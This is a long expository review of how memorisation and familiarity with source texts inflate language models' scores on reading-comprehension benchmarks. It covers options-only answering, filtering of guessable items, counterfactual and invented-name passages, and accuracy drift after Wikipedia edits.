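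A model may use skill and knowledge, rather than a crude trick, to pick the right answer from the options alone, but on a reading test it is still not reading the passage. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of newer models, all of which scored well above chance with only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models often tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, their reconstructions matched the real question 83 per cent of the time when they chose the right option and 9 per cent when they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed several standard checks.

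The makers of a reading test write each set of wrong options for a single question, and some are easy to eliminate. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, made elimination harder by pooling the options of several questions about one passage. On QuALITY, a benchmark of long texts, a model had to match five questions to answers from a list of 20. With the passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3 points lower than on the multiple-choice version, while the weakest models scored 24 points lower, so elimination had accounted for much more of the weaker models' scores.

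### Guessable items on reading tests

People can also answer many reading-test questions without the passage. Liusie and Raina (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, found that when a system could answer a question without the passage, humans often could too. Test designers consider such questions flawed, whether a person or a model is taking the test.

Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, define an item's guessability as the accuracy of good readers who haven't seen the text, and its answerability as their accuracy once they have. The difference measures the item's "text informativity". For German items written by people, text informativity was 0.294 with human test-takers and 0.267 with GPT-4. Because the texts were news stories, the most guessable items were about widely known events.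 Items that asked what the text was about, or what it said on some point, were harder to guess.

This is the same subtraction that underestimated reading in the two-by-two table, but here it measures how much an item depends on its text. A low value means the item is poor evidence of reading, not that a given model failed to read.

By that standard, some popular reading tests are weak. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from RACE, a collection of school English exams, models lost an average of 43 per cent of their accuracy. Their average accuracy with the passages was about 91 per cent, so without them it must have been roughly 52 per cent, or about 36 per cent after the correction for chance. On QuALITY, models lost 56 per cent of their accuracy, but the team had already dropped many of the questions that models could answer without the text.

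A small gap between scores with and without the passage can reflect weak reading as well as strong memory. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) tested trained systems on English exams at four levels of difficulty. Without the passage, accuracy was nearly the same at every level, between 48.6 and 51.4 per cent. With it, accuracy was 90.4 per cent at the lowest level (B1) and 56.9 per cent at C1, the second highest. The passage added only 5.5 points at C1, probably because the system could not understand the harder texts well enough to use them.

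### SagaScale

More recent models seem to score much lower without the passage on a benchmark designed to make answering from memory difficult. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 short-answer questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. The table compares models' accuracy without the book, with the ability to search the book for excerpts, and with the whole book in the prompt. Only the last four models in the table could take in books of up to a million tokens. For models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the scores with reasoning.

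| Model | No book | Searching the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.5 | 46.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.2 | 52.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.3 | 40.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 53.3 | – |
| o1 | 11.7 | 61.1 | – |
| o4-mini | 6.9 | 60.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.4 | 63.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.0 | 64.8 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
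| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 per cent of the questions correctly with the book and 10.4 per cent without it. It therefore answered at least 69 per cent of the questions correctly only when it had the book. Blind guessing rarely produces a correct written answer, so this is strong evidence that the model could find and use information in a very long text.

The low passage-free scores are much weaker evidence about how far memory explains scores in general, because they result from how the questions were selected. Du and colleagues first generated 11,584 questions using Wikipedia and Baidu Baike articles about the novels. They then asked four models to answer without the book, and dropped every question that any of them got right. This filter accounted for most of the questions removed, which suggests that the four models could between them answer a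 large share of the originals from memory. Another filter had kept only questions whose keywords produced plenty of search results, so the candidates tended to cover well-documented parts of the plot.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were three of the four models used to filter the questions, and they had failed every question that remained. When the team asked them those questions again with the same prompt, they got 10.4, 4.4 and 7.3 per cent right, respectively. Either their answers or the grading varied between runs, so a single failure without the book does not prove that a model lacks the answer.

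### Little-known sources

*SciDQA* (Singh, Sarkar and Cohan, 2024) collects 2,937 questions that reviewers asked about machine-learning papers, with answers based on the authors' replies. Few of these papers are as widely discussed as a classic novel, yet GPT-4o's score fell only from 54.03 with the full text to 50.61 with the title and abstract and 48.48 with the question alone. Several smaller models did better without the paper than with it. If fame is what makes passages easy to remember, removing these less famous texts should hurt scores more than removing famous ones.

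The scores average similarity to the reference answer with quality ratings by other language models, rather than counting right answers, so a fluent, relevant answer can earn many of the points without being right. When GPT-4o was given the full paper, its average rating rose only from 63.4 to 66.8, but its score for words and phrases shared with the reference answer rose from 9.0 to 26.2. The model was evidently using the paper, and the combined score hid much of the effect.

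SciDQA suggests that contamination may have affected the results, or that models can produce shallow answers without reasoning about the question. Asking the questions without the passage can't distinguish these possibilities. Documents with invented contents, such as REPLIQA's, make a better baseline for guessing because a model has no memory of them.

### Dropping the items that models can answer

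Benchmark makers often delete questions that a model answers correctly without the passage, as Du and colleagues did. Researchers who test models on edited Wikipedia passages have also used this kind of filter. It removes questions that are poor evidence of reading, but it also removes questions the model answered correctly by guessing and keeps those it guessed wrong.

The number of items dropped because of lucky guesses depends on the rule for dropping them. If models guess independently, a rule that drops an item when at least two of three models get it right would remove about 16 per cent of four-option items and 50 per cent of yes/no items. A rule that drops an item when any of four models gets it right would remove about 68 per cent and 94 per cent.

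Yes/no questions have a further problem, because a model that doesn't know the answers tends to give the same answer to all of them. About 62 per cent of the answers in BoolQ's development set are "yes". Suppose a filtering model has not memorised any of 100 such items and answers "yes" to them all. The filter deletes the 62 it gets right and leaves 38, all with the answer "no".

Suppose two models each understand 60 per cent of the passages, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". When they don't understand a passage, one answers "yes" and the other answers "no".

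| | All 100 items | 38 items after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back on "yes" | 85% | 60% |
| Falls back on "no" | 75% | 100% |

The first model loses 25 points, and the second gets a perfect score. The two models read equally well, but the filter has reversed their order. Neither has memorised any items, yet a researcher could easily mistake the first model's loss for the effect of removing memorised ones. Restoring the original balance of "yes" and "no" answers after filtering could reduce this bias, though items on which the model's default was right would still be missing.

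*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a similar result for four-option questions, using 11,990 from Ukrainian exams for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and rejected any question it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining questions, the model's options-only accuracy fell from 38.3 to 20.4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected by chance, because the filter had selected questions that this model tends to get wrong.

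GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5 per cent of the remaining items right without seeing the questions. The options are complete statements about the law, so a model with more legal knowledge can identify more of the true ones. Filtering a reading test with today's models may likewise leave in items that a later model, which has memorised more, can answer without the passage.

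Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the ranking of models on filtered sets of sentence-reasoning items can depend heavily on which model was used to filter them. The sets can be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

Letting the filtering models abstain prevents some lucky guesses. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, told three models to answer without the files only if they were confident, and dropped a question if at least two answered correctly. This removed just 190 of 1,604 questions. But a cautious model may abstain on a question it half remembers, leaving that question in the benchmark. Researchers who want to keep every question can instead change the passage so that the remembered answer becomes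 wrong.

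## Replacing the names, numbers and facts in a passage

An experimenter can make a remembered answer wrong in two ways. The first is to change a fact about something real, for example by placing the Battle of El Alamein in Portugal. This creates a knowledge conflict, in which the passage supports one answer and the model's parametric memory supports another, and it tests which of the two the model follows. The second is to write a fictitious counterpart, like the passage about Dar Velim, which contradicts nothing the model has learned and so tests how well it answers from the passage alone.

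### False facts about real things

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the first kind of test in its current form in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, they edited the passage to say that it declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They took questions from Natural Questions and from NewsQA, a benchmark built on news articles. A program picked those whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. They mainly tested T5, a Google model that they fine-tuned on questions paired with passages from a search system.

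The team used only items that the model had answered correctly before the change. Afterwards, the model could give the original answer, the substitute or something else. If p_o and p_s are the shares of original and substitute answers, the memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model gives the original answer on 20 of 100 altered items, the substitute on 50 and something else on 30. The ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29 per cent. It excludes the 30 other answers, although they are mistakes too.

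The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and gave the original up to 20 per cent of the time. For the model trained on NewsQA, the share of original answers reached 75 per cent. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent on questions that were in the fine-tuning data or shared an answer with it.

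However, much of this was memory of the fine-tuning data. In one set of results, the ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions the model had trained on, 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers appeared in that data, and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers did not. This looks more like the effect of question-and-answer contamination than of general knowledge, though in the largest models the ratio also rose on the last group.

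T5 also relied more on memory when the passages in its fine-tuning data were less relevant. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to that data, the memorisation ratio on questions the model had trained on fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered questions with unseen answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that later systems showed little memorisation when their search component usually found the answer, and less still when they received more passages. Reading-comprehension benchmarks normally supply a relevant passage, so their conditions favour answering from the text rather than from memory.

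### Which models follow memory

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran a much simpler conflict test on 31 open-weight models. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They also asked about athletes' sports, books' authors, official languages, and companies' founders and headquarters.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Across all six subjects, the rank correlation between model size and the share of memorised answers was 0.53. This is partly because small models know less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any of the books even when the prompt did not contradict the right answer, so they had no memorised answer to give when it did.

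Other patterns were less consistent across models. 17 of the 31 models gave the memorised answer more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, but the two largest Qwen3 models showed no such effect. Further training after pretraining reduced the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

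The wording of the question mattered most. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never gave the memorised capital when the prompt had the usual question-and-answer form. When the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country changed each time, the model gave the memorised capital in 95.0 per cent of cases. Neither result shows that the model generally relies on its memory or on the text. The phrase "of course" also invites a correction, and the prompt did not specify which source to use.

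Fouilhé and colleagues came closer to a reading test when they replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. Every model then followed the text more often, with a median increase of 19 points.

Even so, strong models can do very badly on longer counterfactual passages. In Ma, Peng and colleagues' *MRCEval* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9 per cent of a set of SQuAD questions but only 12.0 per cent of questions about passages that contradict known facts. Mistral-7B, a far weaker model, got 52.0 per cent of the counterfactual questions right. Ma and colleagues kept only items that at least one of three small models had failed, so the 12 per cent is not GPT-4o's success rate on such passages in general. Their prompt also asked for the most appropriate option after reading the passage, without saying that the passage overrides the facts. A model that picks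 the true answer to a question about a false passage may therefore be doing what most users would want.

A more basic problem with using these results to explain benchmark scores is that SQuAD passages mostly agree with what a model has learned. A model that answers "Germany" when the passage has been changed to say "Taiwan" may still have read the original passage to find its answer, and a model that answers "Taiwan" may still have recalled "Germany" when nothing in the original contradicted it.

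### Matching the real and invented items

Invented names avoid the question of which source a model should believe, but comparing scores on real and invented items is fair only if the items are equally hard. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to replace the names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and wrote 900 new questions about them that require two to four steps. They compared these with 900 existing questions, 300 each from HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4's exact-match score was 69.9 on the HotpotQA questions and 53.1 on the new two-step questions.

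In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) object that these are different questions about different passages, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. Wu and colleagues' own figures support this, since GPT-4 scored 57.3 on the MuSiQue questions, 12.6 points below its HotpotQA score, even though both sets are about real things.

CofCA also makes a closer, more convincing comparison, using rewritten versions of another 300 HotpotQA passages and only two-step questions. GPT-4's score fell from 71.35 on the originals to 65.62 after the replacements, and to 63.49 after the translation into Chinese and back. Across the six models tested, the replacements alone lowered scores by 3.8 to 7.9 points. However, the questions for the rewritten passages may not have matched the original questions exactly.

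MemoReason keeps each question fixed. Tighidet and colleagues started from 100 documents, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, and turned each into a template by marking every name, number and date that could change. Each template has 12 questions. There are four question types:

- extractive questions, whose answer is stated in the document
- arithmetic questions
- temporal questions, about dates, ages or durations
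- inference questions, which need some other kind of reasoning

For each type, the answer to one question changes with the replacements, the answer to another stays the same, and a third question cannot be answered from the document, so the model should decline to answer it. The team filled each template with ten sets of invented details, which gave 12,000 fictitious items to compare with 1,200 real ones.

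Written rules keep the invented documents coherent. If a passage reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, a country's name must match the adjective for its people, and a historical figure cannot live to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and names. Fifteen people then checked the templates, which took about 200 hours and led to changes in almost half of the questions and answers. The team searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names did not already exist, and toned down descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter" that would identify the original.

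### How far accuracy falls

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. The table covers questions whose answers changed, and gives drops in percentage points.

| Question type | Smallest and largest drop | Models with a significant drop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 1.9 to 9.3 | 6 of 9 | 3.1 |
| Arithmetic | 1.4 to 7.2 | 6 of 9 | 7.2 |
| Temporal | 2.6 to 15.6 | 5 of 9 | 6.7 |
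| Inference | 7.4 to 15.7 | 8 of 9 | 9.6 |
| All three reasoning types | 6.5 to 8.1 | 9 of 9 | 7.8 |

The drops were largest for inference questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and temporal questions follow patterns that models practise often, whereas inference questions vary more. The largest drop, 15.7 points, was for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The loss of about 7 points on reasoning questions as a group is a steadier result.

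When the right answer stayed the same, the change on reasoning questions ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a significant drop. On questions that the model should decline, scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

Mistakes in the templates could also lower scores on the fictitious documents. If a rule is missing, the invented document may contradict itself, and the model will lose marks on a question that nobody could have answered correctly. One audit found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4 per cent of the set at that time, which the team then corrected. Errors at that rate would be far too rare to explain a loss of 7 points.

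Over all 12 questions per document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67 to 92.30 per cent. That is only 3.37 points, but its error rate rose from 4.33 to 7.70 per cent, and the error ratio is

(100 − 92.30) / (100 − 95.67) = 7.70 / 4.33 ≈ 1.78

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a similar drop, from 69.25 to 66.42 per cent, but its error ratio was just 1.09 because it made so many errors to begin with. The drop in points better shows how much of a score depends on familiar material, while the error ratio is more useful for estimating how often a model will be wrong about, say, a company's internal documents.

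Both averages include the questions whose answers did not change. On the reasoning questions whose answers did change, Claude failed 325 of 3,000 fictitious items, or 10.8 per cent. Its score was 7.8 points lower than on the real questions, so it must have failed about 3 per cent of those, which makes its errors roughly 3.6 times as common on the fictitious items. That ratio is imprecise because Claude made only about nine mistakes on the 300 real questions.

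### Partial replacement and longer reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents in which they replaced only 10 to 90 per cent of the details. A document about the Apollo programme might then combine a real spacecraft with an invented crew, which mixes unfamiliar material with a knowledge conflict. Most of the seven models tested this way were least accurate when 50 to 80 per cent of the details were replaced. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.88 per cent at 80 per cent replacement and was 92.30 per cent at full replacement.

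Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between memory and the text. The recovery was between 0.42 and 0.87 points in six models and close to zero in the seventh, and they did not show that it was statistically significant. If the dip is real, conflict lowers these models' scores only slightly more than unfamiliar material already does. The researchers prompted the models to use only the document, which probably helped.

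Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not remove the disadvantage. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, scored 15.00 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on the real reasoning questions and 12.62 points higher on the fictitious ones, so its gap between the two was 2.38 points wider. The two models also differ in their training. Comparing one model with itself at different levels of reasoning effort avoids this problem. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.10 points at low effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high, and these gaps did not differ significantly.

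### The shortcut rate

A drop in accuracy could mean that a model had been reciting answers about real subjects and tried to do the same with invented ones. One fictitious document describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and founded its current government in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. The original is evidently the article on France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958. A model that recited the French answer would give 14 instead of the correct 11. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong but not a sign of recitation.

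The shortcut rate measures how often a wrong answer to a fictitious item matches the right answer to the real one. It was between 1.0 and 3.2 per cent for reasoning questions in all nine models. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the failures, and that familiarity must help in some less direct way.

The team calculated the share of wrong answers that matched the real-world answer separately for each question, counted it as zero if the model never failed that question, and then averaged over all questions. The resulting percentages can therefore differ from the share of all wrong answers that matched. Claude's average of 2.01 per cent over 300 reasoning questions means that its rates for the individual questions add up to about 6. Each question has ten fictitious versions, so between 6 and 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers could have matched, or between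 2 and 19 per cent. The upper limit is lower for every other model. At least four fifths of Claude's mistakes were something other than the real-world answer, so the conclusion about failures holds, but the margin may be smaller than the published rate suggests.

A low shortcut rate on the fictitious items does not establish that the models answered questions on the real passages without recall. A model could answer every question about France from memory and read the passage only when the country is unfamiliar. On the fictitious items it would read, sometimes make mistakes, and almost never give the French answer. Its shortcut rate would be close to zero even if its whole score on the real documents came from recall, because the rate covers only failures on fictitious items, where the names that might prompt recall are missing.

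Tighidet and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rate for reasoning questions remained low, between 1.95 and 3.22 per cent in the four models they tested. Claude got about 90 per cent of the arithmetic and temporal questions right, so it was taking the altered figures from the text even though the names were familiar. This result is better evidence against habitual recall than the low shortcut rate on fully invented documents. However, the models were told not to use outside knowledge, and most benchmark prompts are less strict.

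The rate can also miss recall that happens partway through a calculation. If the altered document about France gave 1938 and 1949, a model might read the first date correctly but recall 1958 in place of the second. It would then answer 20, which matches neither the original answer nor the correct answer for the altered document, 11.

The most informative figure may be Claude's accuracy of about 89 per cent on the fictitious versions of the reasoning questions, where it could have remembered little. Claude could therefore have scored most of its 97 per cent on the real versions by reading, whether or not it did. If the invented documents were otherwise no harder, familiarity with the real material added at most 8 points on these questions.

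### Are invented names harder to read?

That condition is doubtful, because a reader can use a name for more than recalling facts. "Toronto" is recognisably a city, and "Marie" is probably a woman. An unfamiliar name gives fewer such hints, and a language model may have to process it as several tokens instead of one.

Longpre and colleagues also replaced names with equivalent ones, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", so that there was no conflict and either name counted as correct. T5 still gave some other answer to at least 15 per cent of the questions it had previously got right. Some of these answers differed only in wording, which exact match does not accept, but others were real mistakes.

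Experimenters can compare several kinds of new name to tell whether a model's score falls because the names are strange or because the model can no longer use what it knows about the original ones. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) renamed the person, organisation or place that was the answer to a question. The new name was another answer from the same test set, a name from a list of real ones, or a string of random letters such as "Uqlcs". The table gives exact-match scores for BERT, the 2018 model, after fine-tuning on each benchmark.

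| Name used | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 60.0 | 73.4 |
| From another answer in the test set | 78.7 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| From a list of real names | 78.8 | 54.9 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 49.5 | 25.4 |

On SQuAD, replacing names with random letters lowered scores by 4.3 points, while replacing them with ordinary names from the same test set lowered scores by 2.5. The 1.8-point difference roughly estimates the effect of the random letters' strangeness. On HotpotQA, strangeness accounts for more than two thirds of the loss. The drop with ordinary names is not a pure measure of memory, because an ordinary name in the wrong place can make a passage odd or contradict the model's knowledge.

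TriviaQA's much larger losses probably have to do with the documents that do not support the answer. Training on them encourages a model to learn which names usually go with which questions. Yan and colleagues make a similar argument.

How much scores drop when names are replaced with random letters also depends on the model. RoBERTa and SpanBERT, two successors to BERT, scored 78.6 and 79.1 on the original TriviaQA items, but 35.6 and 51.9 with random letters. SpanBERT was pretrained partly by filling in whole missing phrases, and Yan and colleagues think this made it less sensitive to unusual names. The 16-point gap between the models on the altered items may therefore have little to do with what they remember.

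Even real names can cause difficulty. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models to Low Resource Entity Renaming*, put African names into SQuAD 2.0 passages. People's names caused the most trouble, and larger models handled the new names better than smaller ones. These are all older models, and current ones probably handle unusual names more easily. MemoReason's invented names are also pronounceable, so they are less extreme than random letters.

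MemoReason's checks suggest that strange names are not the whole explanation. The paper changed either the names or the numbers and dates in passages, then tested three models on questions whose answers stayed the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and almost nothing when only the figures did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points with new figures and 1.7 with new names, though the smaller loss could have been chance. A different year is no harder to read than the original, so strangeness cannot explain Qwen's loss with new figures, but conflict with the figures it remembers might.

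If memorisation caused the drop in scores, one might expect the drop to be larger for documents whose names appear most often in the training data. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is public, the correlation between name frequency and the size of the drop was −0.10 and not significant. The test was not very sensitive, since nearly all the documents were about famous subjects.

### Detective stories with the names changed

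Gupta (2025) tried several kinds of replacement on fiction. The *WHODUNIT* benchmark contains more than 500 out-of-copyright mystery stories, and the model has to name the culprit, such as James Windibank in the Sherlock Holmes story "A Case of Identity". Plot summaries of many of the stories are easy to find, so a model could know the culprit without following the clues.

Gupta tested three models from the GPT-4 family with the original names, with all the characters' names swapped, and with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood. Accuracy was highest with the original names, noticeably lower with the swapped names, and in between with the famous names. It was about the same for all three sets of famous names. Gupta suggests that familiar names help the models.

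This counts against the idea that scores drop because the model can no longer use its memory of the culprit. No model could remember a Harry Potter character committing the crime in a Sherlock Holmes story, so if that idea were right, the famous names should have lowered scores at least as much as the swapped ones. Swapped names may conflict with what the model remembers, because a name it associates with the culprit now belongs to someone else, whereas a Harry Potter name has no established role in the plot. A story may also be easier to follow when its characters have distinct, well-known names.

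Changing the names may not stop a model from using its memory of the plot. A model that recognises a story from its events could recall that the stepfather was the culprit, then look for the stepfather's new name in the passage. GPT-4o's results on translated novels suggest that a model can recognise a story without its original wording.

### New documents about real and invented worlds

Models may have a further advantage on real Wikipedia passages over altered ones, because they may have memorised the wording as well as the facts. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by having a language model write new text for both versions. They took connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed everything consistently, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A model wrote more than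 6,000 documents about the invented world, and they then put the real names back to make a parallel set.

The knowledge advantage is the score with real names minus the score with invented ones. Gu and colleagues measured it on about 1,200 questions that require facts from several documents, and on a task in which the model had to navigate from one page to another. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when the models could consult the documents. Both sets of documents were new, so memorised wording could not have caused it. The invented names also give the same kinds of hints as ordinary names, such as that Metrovale is a city, so their strangeness is a less likely explanation than it would be if they were random letters.

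The systems had to find the right documents as well as read them, so part of the advantage may come from better search. A reading-comprehension benchmark removes that step by supplying the passage. Researchers can also avoid invented names by using real edits to Wikipedia articles.

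## Following Wikipedia passages as editors change them

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can see how editors have changed a benchmark passage since the benchmark's makers copied it. Unlike tests that replace names or figures, most edits leave the facts unchanged. A model that recalls the answer will therefore usually still be right, and steady accuracy is weak evidence about whether it relies on recall. A fall in accuracy would suggest either that the model benefits from wording in its training data or that the new version is harder to read.

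### Ordinary edits to SQuAD

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, collected Wikipedia edits to passages from nine benchmarks. (This is not the Wu who led the work on CofCA.) They compared each revision of an article with the next, looked for benchmark passages that matched the earlier version, and replaced them with the later one. Both versions of a passage had to be longer than 500 characters, and in SQuAD the reference answer had to appear in the new text. They left the questions unchanged.

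On the full SQuAD sets, the edits made little difference. The F1 scores of 16 fine-tuned models of BERT's generation fell by 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of their original values. Changes in the scores of seven instruction-following models ranged from a 0.4 per cent rise to a 1.3 per cent fall, except for Falcon-7B's 5.4 per cent fall on SQuAD 2.0.

The losses were larger on two "challenge" sets, which the team built from items that the BERT-type models got right with one version of the passage and wrong with the other. GPT-4o scored 93.2 per cent on the original passages of the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set and 85.9 per cent on the edited ones. But the team chose which version to call the original in order to find as many failures as possible, and the "edited" version was sometimes the older one. The loss therefore can't show that models do worse as a passage diverges from the text they trained on.

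Across 13 models, the average loss was 3.9 per cent on BoolQ, 4.7 per cent on HotpotQA and 22.2 per cent on DROP. The DROP figure deserves little weight. Four of the 13 losses on DROP are almost exactly 1/5, 2/9, 2/11 and 1/3, as one would expect if those models had answered only a few questions correctly to begin with. A 2026 version of the paper gives much smaller losses for DROP.

The position of an edit mattered more than its size. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in only 34.5 per cent of cases where a BERT-type model went from right to wrong on an answerable question, compared with 71.5 per cent of cases where all the models stayed right. The number of bytes changed had almost no correlation with failure.

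### Measuring distance from the training text

A second study, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), tested whether accuracy falls as a passage becomes less similar to the version in a model's training data. It used eight models with public training data: four from the OLMo family, AmberChat, TinyLlama and two versions of Dolly. The largest had 13 billion parameters.

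The table lists the six benchmarks. D(RoBERTa) contains questions that people wrote to make a RoBERTa model answer incorrectly, and WikiWhy contains questions about causes and effects. The last column gives the range of accuracy for the four OLMo models when they answer without the passage.

| Benchmark | Original passages | Edited passages | Questions | Right without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
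| SQuAD 1.1 | 825 | 1,531 | 3,920 | 2.4–5.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 466 | 914 | 4,281 | 52.1–56.5% |
| D(RoBERTa) | 135 | 249 | 376 | 2.1–12.5% |
| BoolQ | 957 | 2,559 | 1,064 | 36.4–61.4% |
| WikiWhy | 193 | 251 | 193 | 0.0–3.4% |
| HotpotQA | 2,948 | 7,350 | 2,970 | 2.8–9.3% |

The team collected edits much as before, but dropped the 500-character minimum and kept every edited version of a passage instead of one. They removed items that a model answered correctly without the passage, except in BoolQ, where too many right answers could have been guesses. For each remaining passage, they took the Wikipedia text with the same article title from the model's training data and measured how similar the two were, using the highest similarity if there were several pieces of text to compare. They then sorted the items into ten bins by similarity, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.0, and calculated the model's accuracy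 in each.

To measure similarity, they used an embedding model called MiniLM to turn each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squares. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. An edited passage that says the same thing in new words should still score high.

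### The fall in accuracy

Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. For the four OLMo models, Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the bin averages on every benchmark except WikiWhy. The mean slope was 65.78 (standard deviation 41.55), which means that accuracy dropped by about 6.6 percentage points from one bin to the next lower one. The mean correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.684. The average slope was 83.50 on SQuAD 2.0, 67.23 on BoolQ and 23.94 on HotpotQA. The other four models also did worse at lower similarity.

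Wu and colleagues also gave doctoral students an equal number of edited items from each similarity bin on four of the benchmarks, without telling them that the passages had changed. Unlike the models' accuracy, the students' accuracy did not consistently fall as the passages became less similar to the originals. The team concludes that the models lose accuracy because the text changed, not because the questions became unanswerable.

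If this is right, it supports a familiarity effect more than answer recall, because rewording does not affect answer recall. The team had also removed most items that a model could answer from memory, and SQuAD 1.1 had few of those to begin with.

### Worse than a coin toss

The most dramatic result is for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on BoolQ. Its accuracy was 71.1 per cent in the highest bin and 12.5 per cent in the lowest one reported, 0.1–0.2. BoolQ's questions have yes/no answers, so a model that ignored the passage and guessed should get about half of them right. Losing the help of a familiar text therefore cannot explain a score of 12.5 per cent.

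The prompt and the scoring rule are a better explanation. The model was instructed to answer TRUE or FALSE, or to return "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered. An output counted as correct only if it included the reference answer, so abstaining always counted as wrong. If a model abstains on 80 of 100 questions and gets 13 of the other 20 right, it scores 13 per cent, even though it was right on 65 per cent of the questions it tried.

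The results without passages suggest that models often abstained. Without the passages, the oldest OLMo model got 36.4 per cent of BoolQ questions right, well below what guessing would give. In the group's earlier study, the BoolQ prompt didn't offer "unanswerable" as an answer, and the average loss was only 3.9 per cent, although those passages were also longer and less heavily edited.

Abstaining may even have been the right response. For most of the other benchmarks, the team checked that a reference answer still appeared in the edited passage. This check doesn't work for BoolQ, because its answers are "yes" and "no" rather than spans of the passage. The team instead inspected the edited BoolQ set and removed passages shorter than 56 characters, or about ten words. The sentence "*Designated Survivor* is an American political thriller television series" is long enough to be kept, but it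 doesn't say where the series was filmed, so a model that abstains after reading it has understood it correctly.

The bin could contain as few as eight items, since 12.5 per cent is one in eight. The team used Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a percentage. For one success in eight, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 47 per cent.

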